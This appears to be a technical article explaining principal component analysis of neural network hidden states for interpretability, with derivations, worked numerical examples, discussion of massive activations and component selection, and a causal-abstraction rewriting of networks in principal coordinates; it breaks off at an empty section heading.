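# Principal component analysis of neural network hidden states, and its use in finding concept subspaces

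## Hidden states and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds mutually perpendicular directions through a cloud of data points and orders them by how much the points vary along each one. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, apply it to hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They then check whether any of these directions correspond to concepts that people would recognise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists gender, sentiment, truthfulness and the visual concepts behind object classification among the concepts researchers have studied with PCA in this way.

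*Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2022) traces one form of principal component analysis (PCA) to Karl Pearson, who in 1901 looked for the lines and planes that fit a set of points with the least error, and another to Harold Hotelling, who in 1933 looked for the directions of greatest variance. A short proof shows that the two forms give the same answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the hidden states of a small recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time, and followed the path of the hidden state from word to word. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), some of the dimensions in Elman's work captured grammatical properties such as number (singular or plural) and verb valency (how many objects a verb takes).

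### What a hidden state is

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. A layer's new list for one input is the hidden state at that layer, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron. If the layer has d neurons, a hidden state is a point in d-dimensional space, and a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. In large language models, d is several thousand.

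A language model breaks its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer researchers usually read hidden states from the residual stream. This is a running vector, one per token, to which each layer adds its output. A layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

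h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention module has made its addition. Following the formula back to the start, the hidden state at any layer equals the vector for the input token plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added since. Information that an early layer writes can therefore persist, and a researcher can look for it in a single vector instead of searching every component of the network.

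### Why single neurons are not enough

Reading a hidden state one neuron at a time sometimes works, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires for images of both cars and cats. In a language model, one neuron might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A high activation is then not enough to identify which of these the input contains.

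Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, can arise just because the network stores its concepts at an angle to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores the strength a of one concept along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and the strength b of another along (−1, 1)/√2. The two directions are perpendicular, so the layer keeps the concepts separate. But the first neuron's activation is (a − b)/√2 and the second's is (a + b)/√2, so both neurons respond to both concepts. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers a and b as separate coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) stresses that a rotation of this kind is enough to make neurons polysemantic.

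A less convenient explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions (a feature is any unit into which one decomposes a hidden state, such as a neuron or a direction). A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. If three features share a plane, with 120 degrees between their directions, a reading along any one of them also picks up minus half the value of each of the others. Networks can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since such neurons can also appear when features do not outnumber neurons.

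The difference between these explanations matters for PCA. PCA recovers concept directions exactly when they are perpendicular and the concepts vary independently and by different amounts. It cannot recover a hundred overlapping features that share fifty dimensions, because it returns at most fifty components, all perpendicular.

Individual neuron axes matter more inside an MLP than in the residual stream. In an MLP, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so one could rotate it and adjust the parts of the network that read from it and write to it without changing the computation. There is therefore little reason to expect a concept in the residual stream to line up with one neuron.

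### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers look for directions in hidden-state space that represent concepts. A direction is a unit vector u, and the projection uᵀh (multiply the matching entries of u and h, then add up the products) measures how far the hidden state h extends along it. A neuron is the special case in which u points along one axis. Some concepts need several directions, which together span a concept subspace. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle in the hidden states of the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, so representing them takes two dimensions.

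The expectation that directions are the right unit goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in such a way that the projection onto the direction approximately measures the concept's strength, and that adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state changes the network's behaviour accordingly. In its strong version this is true of all concepts, so that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions,

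h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where φ₁ is the direction of the first concept and α₁ its strength on the input in question. The weak version claims this only for some concepts.

The idea owes much to a 2013 finding about word vectors by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single gender direction connected both pairs. Such results depend heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

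The results of tests on hidden states can depend on how researchers label the concept. Many of these tests use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on labelled hidden states to predict a concept. One experiment probed a transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which might have counted as evidence against a linear representation of the board. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the network did represent the board linearly.

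Other results count against the strong version, including the circular representation of weekdays and a recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric shells. The weak version is harder to dispute because, as Lee and colleagues observe, a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the "some" features it covers. They propose stating the hypothesis only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and separating the claim that a concept is linearly readable from the claim that the rest of the network uses it. A probe tests only the first claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Geiger and colleagues do not build the hypothesis into their theory of interpretability, preferring to judge the usefulness of any decomposition by experiment.

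PCA is algebra on a table of numbers, so it returns directions for any table, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis matters when someone interprets one of those directions as a concept.

### Deriving the components

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts with N hidden states h₁, …, h_N from the same layer. Choosing the inputs that produce them is a separate problem. Subtracting the states' mean μ from each one gives the centred states xᵢ = hᵢ − μ. PCA is meant to describe how the states spread around their mean, but without centring, the direction with the largest projections may largely reflect where the states lie relative to zero.

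Next form the covariance matrix,

S = (1/N)(x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ).

The covariance matrix S has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two neurons vary together. For any unit vector u, the variance of the centred states xᵢ along u is the average of (uᵀxᵢ)², which equals uᵀSu.

PCA finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S. An eigenvector is a vector v that S scales without turning, so that Sv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because S is symmetric, it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. PCA orders them from largest eigenvalue to smallest as v₁, …, v_d.

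To see that v₁ is the direction of greatest variance, write an arbitrary unit vector as u = c₁v₁ + … + c_d v_d. Since u has length one, the squares c₁², …, c_d² add up to one, and the variance along u is

uᵀSu = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_d c_d².

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest, λ₁, which it reaches when u = v₁. If u must be perpendicular to v₁, then c₁ is zero and the direction of greatest variance is v₂, with variance λ₂. The same argument applies to each later eigenvector, down to v_d. These vectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

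Some textbooks call the vectors "principal axes" and use "principal components" only for the projections of the data onto them. Geiger and colleagues call the vectors themselves "principal components" and describe them as the features that PCA produces.

Pearson's version starts from error. Suppose one keeps only the projection of each centred state onto u and rebuilds the state from it as (uᵀx)u. What the rebuilt state misses is perpendicular to u, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

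|x|² = (uᵀx)² + |x − (uᵀx)u|².

Averaged over all the states, the left side is the total variance, the first term on the right is the variance along u, and the last term is the mean squared reconstruction error. The total does not depend on u, so the direction with the largest variance, which is the first principal component, also gives the smallest error. The same reasoning applies to the first k components together, which leave an error equal to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

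### An example with two neurons

Four inputs to a layer of two neurons produce the hidden states (14, 7), (12, 9), (8, 1) and (6, 3). Their mean is (10, 5). The table gives each centred state as a pair (a, b), with the products used to compute the covariance matrix.

| Hidden state | Centred state (a, b) | a² | ab | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 7) | (4, 2) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| (12, 9) | (2, 4) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
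| (8, 1) | (−2, −4) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| (6, 3) | (−4, −2) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | (0, 0) | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The covariance matrix S has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). Each neuron has variance 10, and the covariance of 8 means that the two tend to be high or low together. The eigenvalues solve (10 − λ)² − 64 = 0, which gives 18 and 2. For λ = 18, the equation Sv = λv requires both entries of v to be equal, so the first component is (1, 1)/√2. For λ = 2, one entry must be the negative of the other, so the second component is (−1, 1)/√2. The eigenvalues add up to 20, the total variance of the two neurons, so the first component explains 18/20 = 90% of the variance and the second explains 10%.

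One can check the result without eigenvectors. The variance along a unit vector at angle θ to the first neuron's axis is 10 + 8 sin 2θ. It is 10 along either neuron's axis, half of the total variance, and it has a maximum of 18 at 45 degrees and a minimum of 2 at 135 degrees. Keeping only the first component leaves a mean squared error of 2, compared with 10 when keeping only one neuron and setting the other to its mean.

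The line along the first component differs from a regression line in how error is measured. *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2019) explains that PCA measures each point's distance perpendicular to the line, while regression measures it along the axis of the variable to be predicted. Here, regressing the second neuron on the first gives a slope of 8/10 = 0.8. The principal component has slope 1 and treats both neurons alike.

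Software usually gets the components from the singular value decomposition, without forming S. Put the centred states into a matrix X, one per row, and factor it as X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Then

S = XᵀX/N = VΣ²Vᵀ/N.

The columns of V are therefore the principal components, and each eigenvalue is λ = σ²/N, the convention in *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023). In the example, the singular values are √72 and √8, so the eigenvalues are 72/4 = 18 and 8/4 = 2. Barez and colleagues instead put the states in columns, which moves the components from V to U. Many programs divide by N − 1 rather than N, which would change the eigenvalues to 24 and about 2.67 but leave the components and the percentages the same.

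### Components arrive without names

PCA is unsupervised, meaning that it computes the components from the hidden states alone, without concept labels or reference to the four inputs themselves, whereas a linear probe needs a label for every state in its training set. An unsupervised method can find a direction that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show what the direction means. A large eigenvalue shows only that the states vary widely along the component. Connecting the component with a concept such as gender or sentiment requires labels or a person to inspect the inputs.

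The sign of a component is also arbitrary. If v is a unit eigenvector, so is −v, with the same eigenvalue. In the example, (−1, −1)/√2 is as valid as (1, 1)/√2. Two programs can return opposite vectors from the same data, so a "high" value along a component has no meaning until someone chooses the sign. When two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the two components satisfies the definition, so only the plane is well defined.

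*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies PCA to real hidden states from sentences in two languages. At each layer, the procedure centres the states of both languages together, fits PCA without using the language labels, and keeps the top 150 components. For each component, it then uses the labels to compute Cohen's d, the gap between the two languages' average positions in units of standard deviation. It selects the component with the largest absolute d and orients it so that positive values correspond to the target language.

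## Choosing and preparing the hidden states

The results of PCA depend on choices that researchers make before running it. They choose which inputs, layer and token to take hidden states from, whether to rescale the states, and how many components to keep. The inputs matter most for finding a concept, because they determine what varies in the data and by how much.

### A corpus, a controlled dataset or averages

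Researchers can use hidden states from a broad corpus to see how the states vary in ordinary use, without choosing a concept in advance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, collected five million hidden states per model from Wikipedia articles and computed components from the first 50,000. But topic, grammar, position in the text and the token itself all vary at once in such a sample, so a particular concept may account for little of the variance and be spread across many components.

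A controlled dataset is a set of inputs built so that one concept varies and little else does. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built several to study truth. In one, every statement has the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and some are true and others false. The statements within each dataset share a sentence structure and subject matter, which differ between datasets.

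Even a controlled dataset can contain a second concept that varies with the first, and PCA alone cannot separate two concepts that always vary together. In the city dataset, the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with the statement's truth. A component that separates true from false statements there might therefore track how likely the text is. Inserting "not" into the statements changed the correlation to −0.63, which helps to tell truth and likelihood apart. Marks and Tegmark also added a dataset of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings.

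Another approach is to average the hidden states for each concept and run PCA on the averages. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) does this for 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor. Three instances of each concept were written in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. This gave 18 inputs per concept and 324 in total. Because every concept appears in the same six forms, if Python code adds the same shift to every concept's hidden states, all 18 averages move equally and centring removes the shift. Ordinary PCA on the same kind of data mostly finds the differences between forms.

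Yuan and Su compared ordinary components with components of the averages in five language models. They took the hidden state for a concept in one form, replaced its coordinates along ten components with those for the same concept in another form, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. With ordinary components, 60 to 74% stayed the same, compared with 90 to 96% for components of the averages, which fits the idea that components of the averages carry something the forms share. But replacing the coordinates along ten random directions left about 99% unchanged, so a high score could also mean that the directions have little effect on the output. Removing the components of the averages did change the output, though less than removing five components that capture form. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because in all five models the reported confidence interval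 for components of the averages lies entirely below the reported score.

Researchers can also run PCA on the differences between paired inputs, a method common in work on gender.

### When the first component is the concept

Suppose half of the inputs have a concept and half lack it, and the two classes have mean hidden states μ₊ and μ₋. The vector d = μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference. Computing it requires labels, which PCA does not use, but PCA can still find the same direction under some conditions.

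The overall mean lies halfway between the class means, at a distance of |d|/2 from each. A centred state is therefore the state's deviation from its own class mean, plus d/2 or minus d/2. Multiplying each centred state by its own transpose and averaging removes the cross terms, because the deviations within each class average to zero. What remains is

S = W + ddᵀ/4,

where W is the within-class covariance, the average of the two classes' own covariance matrices. If a share p of the inputs has the concept, p(1 − p) replaces the factor 1/4. That factor is largest for balanced classes and falls to 0.09 when only one input in ten has the concept.

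The simplest case is the one in which d lies along an eigenvector of W. Adding ddᵀ/4 then leaves all the eigenvectors as they were and raises only the variance along d, by |d|²/4. The first component is the concept direction if

|d|²/4 + (within-class variance along d) > (variance in every direction perpendicular to d).

For example, suppose the class means are 4 apart along d and the within-class variance along d is 1. The total variance along d is then 16/4 + 1 = 5. If the inputs also differ in topic, and the topic direction has variance 9, the first component is the topic direction and the second is d. The concept is still easy to read from the states, because the midpoint between the classes is two standard deviations from either mean. If the researcher restricts the inputs to similar topics and the topic variance falls to 2, d becomes the first component.

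When the mean difference d does not lie along an eigenvector of W, the first component mixes d with directions of within-class variation. Suppose the within-class variance in a plane is 9 along the topic axis and 1 along the second axis, and d, still of length 4, points 30 degrees away from the second axis. The first component then lies 15 degrees from the topic axis and 45 degrees from d. If the topic variance is 2 instead, the first component lies only 7 degrees from d.

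The best direction for classifying new inputs leans away from the topic axis, because topic adds noise along that axis. Marks and Tegmark use the mean difference as their estimate of the direction that represents truth. To classify statements from the same distribution as their training data, they first multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This gives W⁻¹d and amounts to linear discriminant analysis. In the example with topic variance 9, the resulting direction lies at about 4 degrees. The same data therefore give a direction at 4 degrees for classifying inputs, 30 degrees for connecting the class means and 75 degrees for finding the greatest variance.

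Controlled datasets help PCA find a concept by making W smaller. Averaging has a similar effect. Averaging 18 independent states divides their variance by 18, which would reduce a topic variance of 9 to 0.5 without changing the distances between concepts. PCA receives no labels in either case, but the researcher uses knowledge of the concept to decide what may vary, so the dataset design supplies part of the supervision. Yuan and Su call their method supervised because they need to know which concept each input expresses before they can average.

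### Which layer and which token

The choice of layer matters because a network can represent different concepts at different depths. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for statements with a more complex structure, such as two claims joined by "and". To choose a hidden state, they copied states from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement, one layer and token at a time, and looked for those that changed the network's answer. This method selects states that affect the network's behaviour, which picking the layer with the clearest PCA plot does not ensure.

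Other researchers run the analysis at every layer. In Yuan and Su's models, the reasoning concepts stood out most at layer 8 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the best layer in one model does not reliably predict the best layer in another. Searching many layers also makes it more likely that one looks good by chance, so a fair test of the chosen layer needs inputs that were not used to choose it.

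The exact choice of layer may matter less among the later layers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, computed the principal components that cover 95% of the variance at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.1 70B. The subspaces of different layers overlapped little up to about layer 36 to 40, after which the overlap was consistently high.

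One can also pool the hidden states from all layers, as Lee and Vijayan (2026) did in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*. This gives a single set of components for the whole network, so one can follow a coordinate from layer to layer. But the differences between layers add to the variance, and some components may describe depth instead of the input.

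Many studies take the hidden state of the last token. In a language model that reads from left to right, only this state can draw on the entire input. But the state also carries information about the token itself. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of each statement, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, putting true and false statements that ended in "China" in the same cluster. They used the closing punctuation mark instead, which is the same for every statement.

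### Centring and rescaling

Centring is part of PCA, but it is easy to omit when computing a singular value decomposition by hand. The four hidden states from the earlier example, (14, 7), (12, 9), (8, 1) and (6, 3), show what goes wrong. Without subtracting their mean μ = (10, 5), one computes the eigenvectors of

S + μμᵀ,

a matrix with rows (110, 58) and (58, 35). Its first eigenvector is about (0.88, 0.48). The mean itself points along (0.89, 0.45), only 2 degrees away, whereas the correct first component, (0.71, 0.71), is 16 degrees away. The eigenvalues are about 141.6 and 3.4, so the first direction appears to account for 98% of the total. That figure mostly measures how far the four states are from zero.

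The states can be rescaled before PCA by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, so that no neuron dominates because of its scale. This makes sense for a table of heights and incomes, which have different units, but less for the residual stream, where the neuron axes have little special meaning. Rotating the axes before this step would change the result, while ordinary PCA finds the same directions regardless of rotation. Whitening, which rescales every principal direction to equal variance, is unsuitable here because it removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank directions.

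Another option is to divide each hidden state by its norm (its length), so that only its direction counts. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average norm in a small Llama model grows about a hundredfold between the first layer and the last. Variance grows with the square of the norm, so if the layers were pooled without rescaling, the last ones would determine nearly all the components. Lee and Vijayan therefore scale every state to length one and then subtract the mean.

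Rescaling the states to length one discards any information in their length. A cautious researcher can run PCA with and without rescaling. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses centred states without rescaling, then checks how strongly the first component correlates with the states' length at one layer and repeats the analysis at that layer on states rescaled to length one.

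### Massive activations

In transformers, a few tokens can dominate the first principal component because they have massive activations, which are values up to thousands of times larger than usual in a handful of neurons. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in the same two neurons of LLaMA2-7B for every input, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B also has them in two neurons, but only at the first token.

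In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the sudden appearance of very large activations to one layer in each model they studied. In that layer, the MLP and the rescaling step before it enlarge the affected activations several hundred times, and the residual stream carries them to later layers. The affected hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input, so it contains little information about the text.

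The two-class formula shows why so few tokens have such an effect. If the affected tokens form one class, with a share p of 1%, and lie 100 units from the rest, they add p(1 − p)|d|² = 0.0099 × 10,000 = 99 to the variance along one direction. If the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, the first component explains at least 99% of the variance and represents whether a token is the first in its text.

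Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result for states without centring. If M is the squared norm of the first token and R is the sum of the squared norms of the others, the largest singular value satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with the first. As M grows relative to R, one direction takes up nearly everything. An experiment on LLaMA3 8B confirmed the cause. When the researchers deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the opening token, its norm stayed within twice that of other tokens, and no single direction came to dominate in the same way.

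Delisle and Tan measured the effect on PCA with centred states. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first component explained 5% of the variance at the input, 93% in layers 3 to 5, and 6% after the final rescaling step. In untrained copies of the model, it never explained more than about 5%. The next table shows their figures for the middle layer of five models, before and after removing tokens and refitting PCA.

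| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |

Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but hardly helps in Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, which must also have massive activations elsewhere. A more general remedy is to drop hidden states with extreme norms. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of states whose norm was more than five times the median reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. However, the cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, while a cutoff of twenty times removed no states.

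One can also keep every token and either set the first component aside or rescale the states to length one. Two states of length one are at most 2 apart, so a few tokens can no longer dominate the analysis through distance alone. If an experiment later feeds modified states back into the network, those states should still include the first component, because the network uses it. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token when their output would not be useful, a pattern known as an attention sink. Delisle and Tan therefore subtract the first component for their analysis and add it back before running the rest of the model.

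Vision models can have the same problem. DINOv2-base processes an image as a grid of patches, and the first component explained 96% of the variance across them. In a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store such values instead, the first component explained 4%.

Several signs indicate massive activations: the first component explains nearly all the variance, its largest entries belong to a few neurons, and each state's coordinate along it tracks the state's norm. A plot of the first two components shows almost all the points in one clump and a few very far away.

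Earlier researchers called this phenomenon anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. A common measure is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens, which is 1 if they all point the same way. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split this average into the contributions of individual neurons and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated it. Newer measures such as IsoScore* summarise the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix in one number. As *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out, such a number shows how unevenly the variance is distributed but not which directions are responsible, so it cannot replace examining the components.

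### How many inputs

After centring, N hidden states span at most N − 1 dimensions, so PCA can find at most N − 1 components with nonzero variance. Yuan and Su use 18 averages, which give at most 17 components, although their models have 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions. With few inputs, some components will also reflect chance patterns in the sample.

Random matrix theory gives an idea of the size of this effect. If the states are pure noise with variance 1 in all d directions, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the largest one computed from N inputs is close to

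(1 + √(d/N))².

For d = 4,096, this is about 9.1 with 1,000 inputs and 1.7 with 50,000. If we add a concept direction with a true variance of 5, as in the earlier example, the computed first component would be about 53 degrees away from it with 1,000 inputs and 9 degrees with 50,000. The error is usually smaller for real hidden states, because their variance is concentrated in far fewer directions than that of noise. But tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 50,000 tokens from a few hundred articles provide less information than 50,000 independent inputs. Components with nearly equal eigenvalues are especially unstable.

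A practical way to check the components is to apply them to inputs that were not used to compute them. Yuan and Su computed components from 9 of their 18 concepts and tested whether a classifier could identify the other 9 from their coordinates on these components. Its accuracy was between 29 and 36% in the three models for which they list results, well above chance but far below the 53 to 72% they got when they used all the concepts.

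### How many components to keep

The usual way to decide how many components to keep is by cumulative explained variance, the share that the first k components explain together:

(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

One then keeps the smallest k that reaches a chosen level. For example, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses 98% as one such level and tracks k during training to see how many dimensions a network uses.

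The number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance depends on which tokens are included. With all tokens, the first component of GPT-2's middle layer explains 97% of the variance, so a rule that keeps enough components to explain 95% would keep only that one. Without the first token, the first component explains 4%, and the same rule would keep many more. When one component dominates, a high total explained variance can also hide a poor fit to the rest. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state with a few active features from a large dictionary, on Qwen-2.5-7B. These explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

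Three studies from 2026 reported very different numbers. Lee and Vijayan gave six language models prompts with five example word pairs, such as words and their antonyms, followed by a word for the model to pair in the same way. They used six such tasks, with 200 prompts each. The first 30 components, out of several thousand, covered 40 to 90% of the variance, depending on the model and task.

Only a few of the 30 components were clearly connected with the task. For each component, Lee and Vijayan tried to predict the answer word's coordinate from those of the query word and the separator between them. The three best fits had an average R² (the share of variance predicted) between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 after shuffling the answers. They then changed the last separator's hidden state in four of the models on three tasks. Changes along the three best-fitting components altered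 the answer in at least 70% of prompts in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and in 9% of prompts in the other. Changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting components altered it in 0 to 25% of prompts. All six components were among the 30 with the most variance, so high variance did not by itself make a component important for the task.

Xu and colleagues needed many more dimensions. They gave models up to 48 descriptions, each paired with the matching word, and had them name the object in a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". In Llama-3.1 70B, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance rose sharply in the middle layers. Larger models needed more components than smaller ones.

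To find a subspace that the later layers share, Xu and colleagues used a related method, generalised canonical correlation analysis, which looks for coordinates that agree across layers. They chose the subspace's size with a permutation test. They shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times, which destroys any real agreement, and kept only the dimensions that agreed more strongly than 95% of the shuffled versions. This gave about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B. The number of dimensions can't exceed the dataset's 1,854 concepts, so a larger dataset might well give a larger subspace.

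When Xu and colleagues corrupted the example descriptions and then restored only this subspace at about layer 40, the model recovered 91% of the log probability it had lost on the correct word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, random subspaces of equal size often did as well as the chosen one. This is not very surprising, because the chosen subspace has about 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size also covers three quarters of the space.

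Yuan and Su varied the number of components from 1 to 17 and measured how well distances between inputs reflected their concepts. The score rose steeply up to 5 components and levelled off at 8 to 10, so they kept 10. These hold 85 to 87% of the variance between the 18 averages. But there are only 17 components, so 10 would hold 59% even if all had equal variance. The percentage is not comparable with Lee and Vijayan's 40 to 90%, because theirs refers to the variance of individual tokens across all layers.

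## Rewriting the network in its principal components

PCA gives every hidden state d coordinates, one per component, and a researcher can use these in place of the d neuron activations. Later layers take neuron activations as input, so their formulas have to change too. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of reversible rewriting a bijective translation. They prove that the rewritten network matches the original both when it runs normally and when a researcher intervenes on it.

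### The translated network

Geiger and colleagues treat a network as a causal model whose variables are the inputs, neurons and outputs. Each variable has a mechanism, which is a function that computes it from the other variables, such as the weighted sum and nonlinear function that produce a neuron's activation. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants. For example, a researcher might hold one neuron at 3 regardless of the input and run the rest of the network.

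A translation τ turns each setting of the original variables into a setting of new ones. It is bijective if every new setting comes from exactly one original setting, so that an inverse τ⁻¹ can recover it. The mechanism of a new variable X* is

F_X*(v*) = Proj_X*(τ(F_V(τ⁻¹(v*)))).

Read from the inside out, this expression takes a setting v* of the new variables, translates it into the original variables, applies all the original mechanisms F_V, translates the result back into the new variables, and keeps only the value of X*.

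For PCA, τ leaves the inputs, the other layers and the output alone and replaces the hidden state h with its coordinates. If the rows of a matrix P are the components v₁, …, v_d, the coordinates are

c = P(h − μ).

If the next layer computes Wh + b from the hidden state h, the rewritten layer computes WPᵀc + (Wμ + b), which gives the same result.

The earlier example had four hidden states, with mean (10, 5) and components (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when neuron 1 minus neuron 2 exceeds 5, and "no" otherwise. In the new coordinates, neuron 1 minus neuron 2 equals 5 − √2c₂, so the translated network outputs "yes" when c₂ is negative.

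| Hidden state | c₁ | c₂ | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 7) | 4.24 | −1.41 | 7 | yes |
| (12, 9) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 3 | no |
| (8, 1) | −4.24 | −1.41 | 7 | yes |
| (6, 3) | −4.24 | 1.41 | 3 | no |

The original formula uses both neurons, but the formula rewritten in principal components uses only the second component. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance but does not affect the answer.

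Geiger and colleagues give a similar example with a small model that computes whether two binary inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its two middle variables are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, about 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, so each depends on both inputs. The output undoes the rotation by checking whether 1.28 times the first plus 0.60 times the second equals 2. Rotating the middle variables back gives an equivalent model in which each one copies an input and the output checks whether they add up to 2.

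### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns interventions on the new variables. For every hard intervention i* on the translated network τ(M), there is a matching intervention I on the original network M such that

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(τ(M)_i*),

where Solve gives the values that all the variables take once the intervention is in place. One can therefore intervene on the original network and translate the outcome, or translate first and intervene on the new variables, and get the same result.

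The proof constructs a matching intervention that applies the original mechanisms, translates the result, overwrites the chosen new variables, and translates back. When we translate the outcome, τ and τ⁻¹ cancel, leaving exactly the values that the translated network has under i*.

Fixing a coordinate does not usually fix a neuron's value. If a researcher sets c₁ to zero, the state (14, 7) becomes (11, 4) and (12, 9) becomes (9, 6). Neuron 1 is then 11 or 9, depending on what the original mechanisms computed, so setting it to a constant cannot reproduce the intervention. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to what they call interventionals, which can define a new mechanism in terms of the old one.

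Interventions on coordinates still have two useful properties of hard interventions. Setting two different coordinates gives the same result in either order, and setting the same coordinate twice leaves only the second value. Geiger and colleagues propose calling variables "modular features" if they have these properties and can be obtained through a bijective translation.

Overlapping directions, such as the three in a plane described earlier, can lack the first property. Moving the state along one of them also changes its projections onto the other two, so setting the second projection changes the first, and the result depends on the order in which they are set. With perpendicular components, moving along one leaves the coordinates along the others unchanged.

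### Rows, columns and the mean

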